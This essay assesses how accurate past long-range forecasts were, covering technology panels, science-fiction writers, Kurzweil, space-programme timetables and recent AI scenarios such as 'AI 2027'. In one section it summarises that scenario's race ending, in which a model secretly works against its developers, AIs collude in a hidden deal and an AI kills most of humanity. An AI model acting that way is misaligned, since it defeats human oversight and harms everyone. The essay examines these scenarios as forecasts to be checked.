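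The panels' results also don't justify a general verdict on experts, because nearly all of the results come from RAND's 1964 study. By 2018, only 19 of the 58 predicted events had happened, on average about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. The panels were wrong about most of the other 39.

None of these forecasts included usable probabilities. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers some that did. In 1988 and 1997, a small group of forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

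The team graded each forecast with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 to the others' 0.092. Errors grew with the forecast horizon on both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast on borders.

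Accuracy therefore falls as forecasts look further ahead, though how much depends on the subject. The sample is tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and they concede that a sceptic could attribute the result to easy questions in a calm period of history.

### How 14% and 0.76 can both be right

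The most favorable long-range result comes from a US Army study. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including one novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit in between. The average was 0.76, more than five times the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons.

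The two studies counted different things as success. For Kott and Perconti, a technology had to exist by 2020 *or earlier*, anywhere in the developed world, as a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. It didn't have to arrive near the predicted date. Fye and colleagues did require that. One of RAND's 1964 forecasts shows how much this can matter. The panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. Under an "or earlier" rule this is a success. Under the 30% rule the weapon had to arrive between 1978 and 1990, so the forecast fails, for being decades too late. (Mullins's team suspected that it had misread what the panel meant.)

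Of the 423 predicted events in Mullins's data, 236 (56%) had happened at some point, but only 152 (36%) had happened close enough to the predicted date. When Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods, they found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as right | Result |
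|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Mostly under 20 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423, on many subjects | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | 20–30 years | Ready by 2020 or earlier, with partial credit | 0.76 |

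The rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, which may have removed some of the worst forecasts. Their list also includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and a forecast that no aircraft would carry laser weapons, so one of the two was almost certain to come true. They also didn't count technologies that nobody foresaw, although failing to anticipate a weapon can hurt an army as badly as preparing for one that never comes. They admit that this omission is serious.

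They also report that a still higher share of forecasts, 89%, pointed towards research that had advanced and was still attracting money. That standard is too generous to be useful here, because a forecast of working fusion power plants by 2020 would have met it.

Kott and Perconti's most useful result is that accuracy varied by kind of technology. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles. Forecasts about sensing alone scored 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. Kott and Perconti found that chance was unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, which matches the one Albright found in forecasts from three decades earlier. They say the reasons for it are far from obvious.

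### Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil

The track records of individual futurists are more disputed than any of these studies, because the people scoring them usually have a stake in the result. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. People often replied that nobody can see that far ahead. To test this, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers famous for their stories rather than their accuracy.

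*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either." The team searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and graded the predictions it found. Most had no clear date, so the team generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The table shows the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, as presented in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The "all" column counts ambiguous cases and near misses as failures, while Karnofsky's percentages exclude them.

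| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, without the ambiguous | Right, out of all | Difficult ones right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov and Clarke predicted information technology well and heavy machinery badly, at least in these examples. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, but he also predicted that even ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected people to be able to do business from Tahiti as easily as from London, and he also expected huge fusion-powered factories to extract metals from seawater.

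Karnofsky calls the three novelists' forecasts collectively "mediocre" but not hopeless. He argues that they were casual guesses, whereas people who forecast advanced AI have spent thousands of hours on evidence and counterarguments. If casual guesses can come close to half right, he reasons, the careful forecasts deserve to be taken seriously.

A harsher critic, who grades predictions strictly as written, thinks these scores are inflated. Leech's team marked some passages as right that hardly predict anything, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Leaving out near misses also raises the writers' scores, because strict grading would count them as wrong.

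A small test with language models suggests the grades depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had models extract and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, using the same scale as Leech's team. Ten predictions matched ones the team had found, and seven of those got the same grade. The models generally graded more harshly than the team. The number of predictions in a text is also partly a matter of opinion, since one model found as few as 6 in the article on some runs and as many as 17 on others.

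Assessments differ most for Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who has long predicted that computing power will transform everything. Peter Diamandis, who founded an organisation with Kurzweil, counts 127 of 147 predictions as correct or "essentially correct", or 86%. The same harsh critic checked the list Diamandis cited and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%.

Other gradings fall in between. Volunteers assessed predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They rated about as many of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky places this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". The critic replies that if you average the volunteers' grades for each 2019 prediction, only 3 of 105 are clearly true.

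The 7% figure is probably too low if direction matters more than dates. Kurzweil expected software to transcribe speech for deaf people in the early 2000s, and it counts as a miss because it arrived a decade or more late. But 86% isn't credible under any rule that holds a forecaster to a date.

Kurzweil's misses also had a common cause. He expected nearly everything to grow rapidly, as computing power had. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the US, and the rise wasn't speeding up.

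This weakens Karnofsky's argument but doesn't refute it. A hit rate averaged over safe and bold predictions doesn't apply to the bold ones alone. Kurzweil's hits tended to be safe, such as the wide use of cochlear implants by 2019. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, which is better evidence that someone can be both bold and right. However, the raters judged difficulty in 2022, when they could already see which predictions had come true, and those predictions tend to look easier in hindsight.

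### What carries over to forecasts about AGI

The record gives some reason to trust forecasts about software more than forecasts about factories, power plants and spacecraft. Two studies of different decades and technologies found the same gap, but it won't necessarily hold for every physical technology. If Albright's explanation is right, computers were predictable because their cost fell steadily for a long time, and the same is true of some physical technologies. Solar panels have been getting cheaper for decades, so forecasts about them may hold up well. Nobody has built any part of a Dyson swarm, so there is no trend to extend. Robots also complicate the pattern, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about both robots and computers were better than average, and couldn't explain why from their data.

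The date in a forecast deserves more suspicion than the predicted event. A forecast made in 2026 for 2045 has a horizon of 19 years, well within the range of these studies. If it does as well as the technology forecasts that Mullins scored, it has a bit more than a one-in-three chance of being right, even if any date between about 2039 and 2051 counts as correct. If it does as well as the long-range forecasts in Fye's study, the chance is one in seven. Most of those forecasts were also less radical than the ones about AGI. Typical examples concerned the fuel efficiency of American cars or the world's population.

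However, all these forecasts covered periods when people did the research. If AGI makes research much faster, many things that Albright's panel marked "Not Yet" could arrive in quick succession, and the record of past forecasts would be a poor guide to their timing.

Forecasting records from quiet periods also favour people who expect little change. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters about the risk of nuclear war. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% over the next ten years, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists got the better Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. Had a war broken out in the first decade, their score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Someone who always predicts that no upheaval will come will look skilled until one does, and we can't tell from past scores alone whether AGI will be one.

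Kott and Perconti also dropped conditions when they scored forecasts. When a source said that a weapon might be ready by 2020 if research went well, they graded the claim that it *would* be ready. That is reasonable for an army deciding what to buy, but it doesn't suit most forecasts about industry after AGI, which depend on AGI arriving by some date. If AGI never arrives, a scorer who drops the condition will mark these forecasts wrong, although nobody will have learned how fast industry would have grown with it.

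## What past forecasters expected in space

Forecasters in the 1960s expected people to be living on the Moon by the early 1980s and to have walked on Mars by 2000. Neither has happened, and nobody has stood on the Moon since December 1972. The same forecasters were much more accurate about satellites and robotic probes. That accuracy matters for AGI forecasts, which mostly concern sending machines into space.

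### The timetables of the 1960s and 1970s

In December 1960, President Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that landing people on the Moon would cost at least $26 billion and could not happen until after 1975. Eisenhower wasn't interested, but four months later Vice President Johnson told President Kennedy in a memorandum (reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*) that the US could do it by 1966 or 1967. The landing came in 1969, a little later than Johnson's date and well before the advisers'. Rocket engineering had hardly changed between the two forecasts, but the Soviet Union had put the first man in orbit and the US had a new president willing to pay for a landing.

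Forecasts then became bolder. In October 1961 the Associated Press reported a timetable from H. H. Koelle, a researcher at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, in a story reproduced in *Wednesday, October 11, 1961* (2011). He expected a permanent station on the Moon in 1970, the first crewed expeditions to other planets between 1972 and 1974, and a lunar settlement by 1975.

RAND's 1964 panel on space was more cautious but expected the same things. Its members agreed closely about events less than 15 years away, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm official timetable for those years, so the experts were partly repeating NASA's plans. They agreed less about when rocket propellant would be made on the Moon. The median date was 1990, but a minority correctly expected it to take at least 50 years, if it happened at all, because carrying the machinery there would be prohibitively expensive.

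*The Year 2000*, by Kahn and Wiener, listed permanent crewed satellites and lunar installations among its very likely innovations, along with reusable boosters for economical launches. It listed "substantial" crewed bases on the Moon or planets among the less likely ones.

The most official forecast, the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), came two months after the first Moon landing. A committee under the vice president wrote it for President Nixon and concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. NASA had outlined a mission for 1981, but the committee recommended aiming for a landing before the end of the century. It also thought a lunar base was possible in the late 1970s. According to Space Daily, NASA's internal plans that summer had the base ready by 1976 and a space shuttle by 1977.

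The physicist Gerard O'Neill made the most ambitious forecast. In a 1974 article in *Physics Today*, he proposed rotating cylinders in space, built mostly from lunar material, with farms and towns on their inner surfaces. The first would house 10,000 people and cost about $30 billion, roughly as much as Apollo. It could be ready in 1988 at the earliest. Its inhabitants would help build a larger colony, whose inhabitants would help build the next, and by 2008 a single colony might hold millions of people.

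| Forecaster | Prediction | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's advisers, 1960 | People land on the Moon | After 1975 | 1969 |
| Johnson, 1961 | People land on the Moon | 1966 or 1967 | 1969 |
| Koelle, 1961 | Large crewed space stations | 1968–69 | Small Soviet station in 1971, larger US one in 1973 |
| Koelle, 1961 | Lunar settlement | 1975 | Not yet |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Worldwide satellite communication | 1968 | 1969 |
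| RAND panel, 1964 | Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | By 1984 | Not yet |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Permanent lunar base | By 1984 | Not yet |
| RAND panel, 1964 | People land on Mars | By 2000 | Not yet |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Satellite television direct to homes | By 2000 | Common by the 1990s |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Reusable boosters for economical launches | By 2000 | Reused from the 1980s, economical only from the late 2010s |
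| NASA planners, 1969 | Space shuttle | 1977 | 1981 |
| Space Task Group, 1969 | People land on Mars | 1981 at the earliest, goal of 2000 | Not yet |
| O'Neill, 1974 | Colony of 10,000 people | 1988 at the earliest | Not yet, and no station has held more than 13 |

In the table, satellites and launch vehicles arrived within a few years of the forecast, although the vehicles cost far more than planned. Almost nothing that required people beyond Earth orbit happened, with the Moon landing as the main exception.

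Robotic exploration progressed faster than expected. The RAND panel's chronological list places small probes leaving the solar system after a crewed landing on Mars. Pioneer 10, a NASA probe launched in 1972, passed the orbit of Neptune in 1983 and kept going. In 1945, Clarke proposed large communication stations with living quarters for a crew, but electronics became reliable enough that communication satellites didn't need one.

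### Musk's dates for Mars

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to settle Mars, and since 2011 he has given dates for the first people to land there.

| Year of statement | When Musk expected people to reach Mars |
|---|---|
| 2011 | In 10 years at best, 15 to 20 at worst |
| 2016 | 2025, after a launch in 2024 |
| 2017 | A crewed flight in 2024, with cargo ships landing in 2022 |
| 2020 | About 2026, or 2024 with luck |
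| 2022 | 2029 |
| 2024 | Crewed flights in 2028, if uncrewed landings went well |
| 2025 | Possibly 2029, more likely 2031 |

Musk often called these dates aspirational or attached conditions to them, and the worst-case date from 2011 has not quite passed. But every central date that has come due was too early. Between 2016 and 2025, the expected landing moved from 2025 to 2031, a slip of six years in nine. If the date kept slipping at that rate, the landing would happen in about 2043. Extrapolating from two points is hardly a forecast, but it gives a reason not to take the latest date at face value.

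In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, whereas one on Mars would take more than twenty. He said work on the Mars city would begin in about five to seven years.

Unlike the crewed Mars landings that forecasters predicted, reusable rockets did arrive, though later than Musk had hoped. SpaceX first landed an orbital booster in 2015, reflew one in 2017, and was reusing them routinely by the 2020s.

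### Why the forecasts failed

Forecasts like these can fail because what they predict is physically impossible, the engineering proves too hard, governments stop paying for it, or nobody else wants to buy it.

Physics explains almost none of the missed forecasts. No known law prevents a lunar base, a trip to Mars or even O'Neill's first cylinder. RAND's panel on scientific breakthroughs gave a median date of 2063 for controlling gravity, and Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the panel hadn't rejected the idea outright. Gravity control may well be physically impossible, but the forecast date hasn't arrived yet.

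Engineering explains more, and the space shuttle is the clearest case. The Space Task Group wanted a vehicle that would fly to orbit and back like an airliner, and in the early 1970s NASA expected about 50 flights a year. The busiest year had nine, because each shuttle needed lengthy inspection and repairs between flights. Two of the five shuttles that flew in space were destroyed along with their crews. Project Syndicate's *the dream of space* recounts that Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Moon rocket, once predicted that preparing for the first lunar voyage would take 364 shuttle launches in less than a year. The shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years. Early planners also wanted a space station where crews could assemble expeditions to the Moon and planets. The 1984 US station plan still included some of these capabilities, but they disappeared as its cost grew.

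The price of reaching orbit shows the shuttle's failure. The figures below are rough and in early-2020s dollars. They depend on whether one includes development costs and assumes full loads.

| Period | Rocket | Price per kilogram to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s and early 1970s | Saturn V | $5,000–10,000 |
| 1980s | Space shuttle | $50,000–65,000 |
| 1990s and 2000s | Commercial rockets such as Ariane and Proton | $5,000–20,000 |
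| 2010s | Falcon 9 | About $3,000 |
| 2020s | Falcon Heavy | $1,500–2,500 |

For about 40 years, launches cost no less than they had during Apollo. The planners of 1969 had assumed that a reusable vehicle would lower the price, and everything else on their list depended on that reduction.

Engineers never got far enough with a lunar base or a Mars ship to learn how hard they were to build, because the money ran out first. NASA's funding began to fall well before the first Moon landing, though people often date the decline to the end of Apollo. The agency received about 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, its peak year. The Space Task Group reported that by 1969 NASA's annual spending had already dropped from almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and its workforce, including contractors, had shrunk from 420,000 to about 190,000. Today NASA gets roughly 0.35% of federal spending, partly because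 the federal budget is much larger. After inflation, its budget is a bit less than half of what it was in 1966.

The committee also understood why support was weakening. It wrote that "the race with the Soviets has been won" and that the public no longer felt the frustration over Soviet successes that had helped Kennedy get the Moon programme accepted. It recommended a Mars goal anyway. Nixon declined to adopt that goal and in 1972 approved only the shuttle.

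A programme that loses its government funding can survive if someone else wants what it makes. Telephone companies and broadcasters paid for communication satellites, and armed forces and weather services paid for others, so the satellite industry kept growing after 1969. A lunar base had no such customer. O'Neill saw this problem and proposed that space colonists build solar power stations in orbit and sell electricity to Earth. But the electricity would have had to compete with coal and gas, and later with solar panels on the ground, and at shuttle launch prices it would have been too expensive.

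I think the lack of a buyer is the most fundamental of these causes. The US government paid for the Moon landings to beat the Soviet Union, and once it had won, it had little reason to fund more.

### Crewed spaceflight in late 2026

About ten people are normally in orbit, on the International Space Station and China's smaller Tiangong station. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon and back on Artemis II, the first people to travel that far since 1972. Artemis, NASA's programme for returning to the Moon, has also fallen behind schedule. In 2019 the White House told NASA to land people there by 2024.

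NASA now aims to land astronauts on the moon in 2028. Artemis III, once meant to be the landing, has become a test in Earth orbit, in which astronauts will practise docking with a lunar lander. It is due in 2027, but NASA had announced no firm launch date by late October (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026). SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin are each building a lander. Two years before the planned landing, NASA has not chosen between them, and it will not do so until testing makes one the obvious choice (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). China's stated goal is to land its own astronauts by 2030.

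Competition between two countries led to the first crewed Moon landing, and two countries are competing again. This race could also end in budget cuts once one of them wins. A crewed mission to Mars is further off, since no government has funded one and set a launch date.

### Would AGI remove the obstacle?

People who expect AGI to open up space can reply that all these failures happened when skilled labor was scarce. Apollo needed 420,000 people. If AGI can do the work of millions of engineers and technicians for the price of running computers and robots, a lunar base might no longer need a national effort.

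This is only half right as history. In 1969 the US had plenty of people who could build Moon rockets, since some 230,000 had just left the program because nobody was paying them to stay. But their wages accounted for much of the program's high cost. Propellant makes up less than 1% of the price of a Falcon 9 launch, and most of the rest pays for human work, either directly or through suppliers. Cheap labor would therefore help even where skilled labor was never scarce.

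AI would help most with engineering. AI workers could check designs, run simulations, and inspect a vehicle between flights for far less than the shuttle's technicians cost. They could also avoid some problems, because machines need no air, food or trip home. The Space Task Group wanted years of medical research before sending anyone on a Mars flight of 500 to 600 days, and the longest single spaceflight so far is 437 days. A robot factory could leave without waiting for that research.

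Cheap labor wouldn't remove every delay. Good opportunities to leave for Mars come about every 26 months, so there will be only about eleven between now and 2050. Engineers who learn from one landing before designing the next would get few tries, however fast they think. They could send many different designs at each opportunity, but that would take more rockets and money. The Moon doesn't have this problem, since a spacecraft can get there in days at almost any time of year.

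O'Neill's first colony would cost roughly $230 billion in today's dollars. If automation cut that by 90%, it would cost about $23 billion, a little less than NASA's annual budget. A government or a rich company could pay that on its own, but it would still have to want a colony more than the other things the money could buy. AGI also wouldn't by itself make governments grant launch licences or let anyone mine the Moon.

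Cheap labor helps least with the lack of buyers. If robots can build solar power stations in orbit cheaply, they can also cover deserts with solar panels cheaply, so electricity from orbit would compete no better than it did in O'Neill's day. Space industry would find more buyers only if industry on Earth ran short of land, sunlight or permits, or if customers wanted something that is better made or done in space. The main candidate at the moment is computing, which would give AI companies a reason to pay for launches.

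## AI scenarios since 2021 and how they have been scored

Since 2021, forecasters have published several detailed, year-by-year scenarios for how AI might develop. Two of them, both led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, are now old enough to grade in part. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* alone in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. Two other scenarios, Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, go further into the 2030s, and most of their claims about that period can't be checked yet.

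### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote down what seemed most plausible for 2022, then built each later year on the one before, up to 2026. He didn't expect every detail to come true. In his story, companies spend over $100 million on training a model and earn it back within about a year, and the US restricts chip exports to China. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer in "bureaucracies", where copies of a model pass notes and check each other's work. People now call such systems agents. The story stops in 2026, when AI assistants finally become useful but have not yet raised GDP growth.

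An outside reader graded the claims for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), using the scale that Leech's team had applied to Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. A claim scores 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it is right. It also gets a difficulty score from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The grader found 35 claims:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
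|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The grader reports an average correctness of 1.43, although the counts in the table give 1.34. Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, while Kokotajlo was predicting at most three and a half years ahead.

These grades are fairly subjective. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. Other readers would have graded some claims differently. For example, the grader counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive hits, but Collier (2026), who went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, pointed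 out that developers did train some bigger models that year.

Two of Kokotajlo's misses stand out. He expected many new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three could make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological camps, each with its own technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks nobody outside the bot farms knows how much covert persuasion goes on.

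Some events came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, notes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the US restricted chip exports in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and that an AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. Overall, the grader thought Kokotajlo had done better on technical claims than on social ones and had slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

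### AI 2027 and its two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* the same way, one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and by the end of the year its AIs outdo humans at everything. That autumn, researchers find signs that the newest model is working against them. A committee has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

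In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and the physical world starts to change quickly:

- **2028:** The US and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive the red tape. By December the zones make a million robots a month.
- **2029:** The two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one. It is secretly a deal between the AIs.
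- **2030:** Factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. In the middle of the year the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots begin to spread through the solar system.
- **2035:** Trillions of tons of planetary material circle the Sun as rings of satellites.

In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control, and the story also closes with rockets leaving to settle the solar system.

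The title of *AI 2027* has misled many readers about its dates. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. A median can fall later than the most likely year because the possible dates extend far into the future. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI will probably come after 2030. One author, replying to a sceptic's post called *My AI predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about an 80% chance that things would go more slowly.

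### How the claims for 2025 and 2026 turned out

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario before others did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers 15 numerical predictions and measures the pace of real progress on each relative to the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level after six months and the real world takes nine, the pace is 67%. The overall pace was about 65%.

That figure depends on how one averages. The project averaged by category so that computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted and accounted for seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. This gave a lower figure than a plain average of all 15 (75%) or the median (84%). The project also judged most of the scenario's qualitative statements for 2025 to be on pace, but some were easy. It says one passage, about how companies train models, was already true when the scenario came out.

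In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90% in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Between the two estimates, they had dropped two groups of predictions from the list: the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, one of which had been a clear miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had done well. So the rise doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up.

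| Claim | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leader's margin over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
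| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Under way | No sign of it |

The September 2026 revenue figures come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all underestimated it. He calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but he cites the authors' own estimate of its pace, 70–90%, so he hasn't graded the scenario independently. His comparison does show that a scenario many people dismissed as science fiction was closer than most of the cautious forecasts. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls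 "woefully off".

Lifland and colleagues count the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", as a clear success and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. In the latter, the Chinese government nationalises AI research and gathers its chips at one giant site. Their largest error was about public opinion, because the survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI, though they now wonder whether they picked the wrong survey. A few claims are due to be checked this month, such as a 30% rise in the stock market over 2026.

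The sharpest outside criticism concerns how long a task AI can handle. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses new data from OpenAI and Google on how well their AI does real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the original *AI 2027* curve gives task lengths more than 110 times those in the companies' data. Naam also extended METR's benchmark results to September 2026 and got tasks of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

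The AI Futures Project, by contrast, found that task lengths grew at 1.04 times the predicted speed. Some of the disagreement may come from an error in the curve that Kokotajlo and colleagues first published, which rose too steeply. Against that curve, the project's figure is 0.66. But most of it comes from the two assessments measuring different things. The project compared a forecast of METR's benchmark with later results on the same benchmark. Naam asked whether the benchmark reflects ordinary work, which is messier and harder to grade automatically. It's quite possible that the forecast was right and the benchmark exaggerates how close AI is to replacing researchers.

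Naam had little data from Anthropic, and he acknowledges the objection that the company may be far ahead of the other two. METR has also found that Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's AI research. The dispute matters for the rest of *AI 2027* because its 2027 chapters depend on AI doing research, not only passing tests.

### Does a good record on software carry over to robots?

None of the graded claims is about robots or spacecraft. The scenario covers the events that matter most for the 2030s and 2040s in a few paragraphs of the race ending and a box on how fast a robot economy might grow. These events depend on assumptions that the rest of the story doesn't need. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that superintelligent planners could convert civilian factories about five times faster than they were converted to war production in the Second World War. They base their estimate of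 later growth on the fact that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Both extrapolations could be wrong even if every claim about chips and coding came true.

The satellite rings need still more. Suppose the zones make 100 million tonnes of machinery in 2028, close to the weight of all the cars the world builds in a year. If their output doubles every year, they will have made about 13 billion tonnes by the start of 2035. Even one trillion tonnes of satellites would take nearly 80 times that much. If output doubles every six months instead, their total passes a trillion tonnes during 2035. The scenario predicts that the doubling time will shrink, perhaps eventually to weeks, but nothing in the record so far tests this.

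*AI 2027* describes its forecasts for later years as less certain. Its forecast up to the end of 2026 came largely from extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, it says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Albright similarly attributed the success of old computing forecasts to a steady trend that forecasters could extend, but there is no such trend for the robot factories in *AI 2027*.

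Collier put a version of this objection to Kokotajlo, that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this but now thinks it's a myth. In 2021, he had expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026, and the real number is over a billion. Collier replied that she had asked about physical things, not how widely people use AI. Kokotajlo answered that chip factories were only one physical item among many, that he had never predicted robots everywhere, and that he had also predicted that there would be no self-driving cars.

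That is a fair defence of the 2021 essay. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so on that point he was too cautious if anything. But the defence also means that he has hardly any record on physical industry. Neither his one overestimate about chip factories nor his success with chatbots shows whether he would be right about robots.

Kokotajlo's better argument is that economic growth has sped up before and that nothing in physics limits it to 10% a year. He points out that growth was once far slower than it is now, and that rabbits and grass reproduce in weeks. People can examine whether factories can do anything similar by studying machines and materials, without knowing how well he predicted ChatGPT. When Collier asked how far the 2021 essay should make her trust *AI 2027*, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He added that the newer scenario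 covers fewer years but more technological changes, which makes it harder to get right.

His answer seems about right, as an example with invented numbers shows. If someone gave the software half of the story a 30% chance, and the industrial half a 20% chance if the software half came true, the chance of both would be 6%. If the good record then raised the first number to 60%, the chance of both would double to 12%. The 20% would stay the same, because only evidence about factories, energy and launch can change it.

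The AI Futures Project compares the scenario with reality and then slows the rest of the timetable to match. It does this for coding and for the rise of superintelligence. Applying a pace of 75% to the whole race ending would have the zones making a million robots a month in spring 2030 and the satellite rings in place by about 2038. These dates look reasonable, but they call for the same caution because they assume that a pace measured on revenue and software also applies to steel, permits and rockets.

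The political assumptions behind the robot build-up are probably weaker than the technical ones. The grader of *What 2026 Looks Like* found its claims about society less accurate than its technical claims, and the clearest misses in *AI 2027* so far concern public opinion and the Chinese government. The build-up requires two rival governments to waive their rules within months, hand the planning to AI, and let the zones spread around the world, all while voters are losing their jobs.

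### Two scenarios that run to 2040

Laine published *A History of the Future* in three parts in early 2025, under the name L Rudolf L. He assumed that current trends in AI would continue and chose to make specific guesses where other writers stay vague. In the story, physical change happens more slowly than in *AI 2027*. AI takes over office work first, and an automated robot economy develops during the 2030s. Nobody seems to have graded the scenario claim by claim, and much of it is set after 2030.

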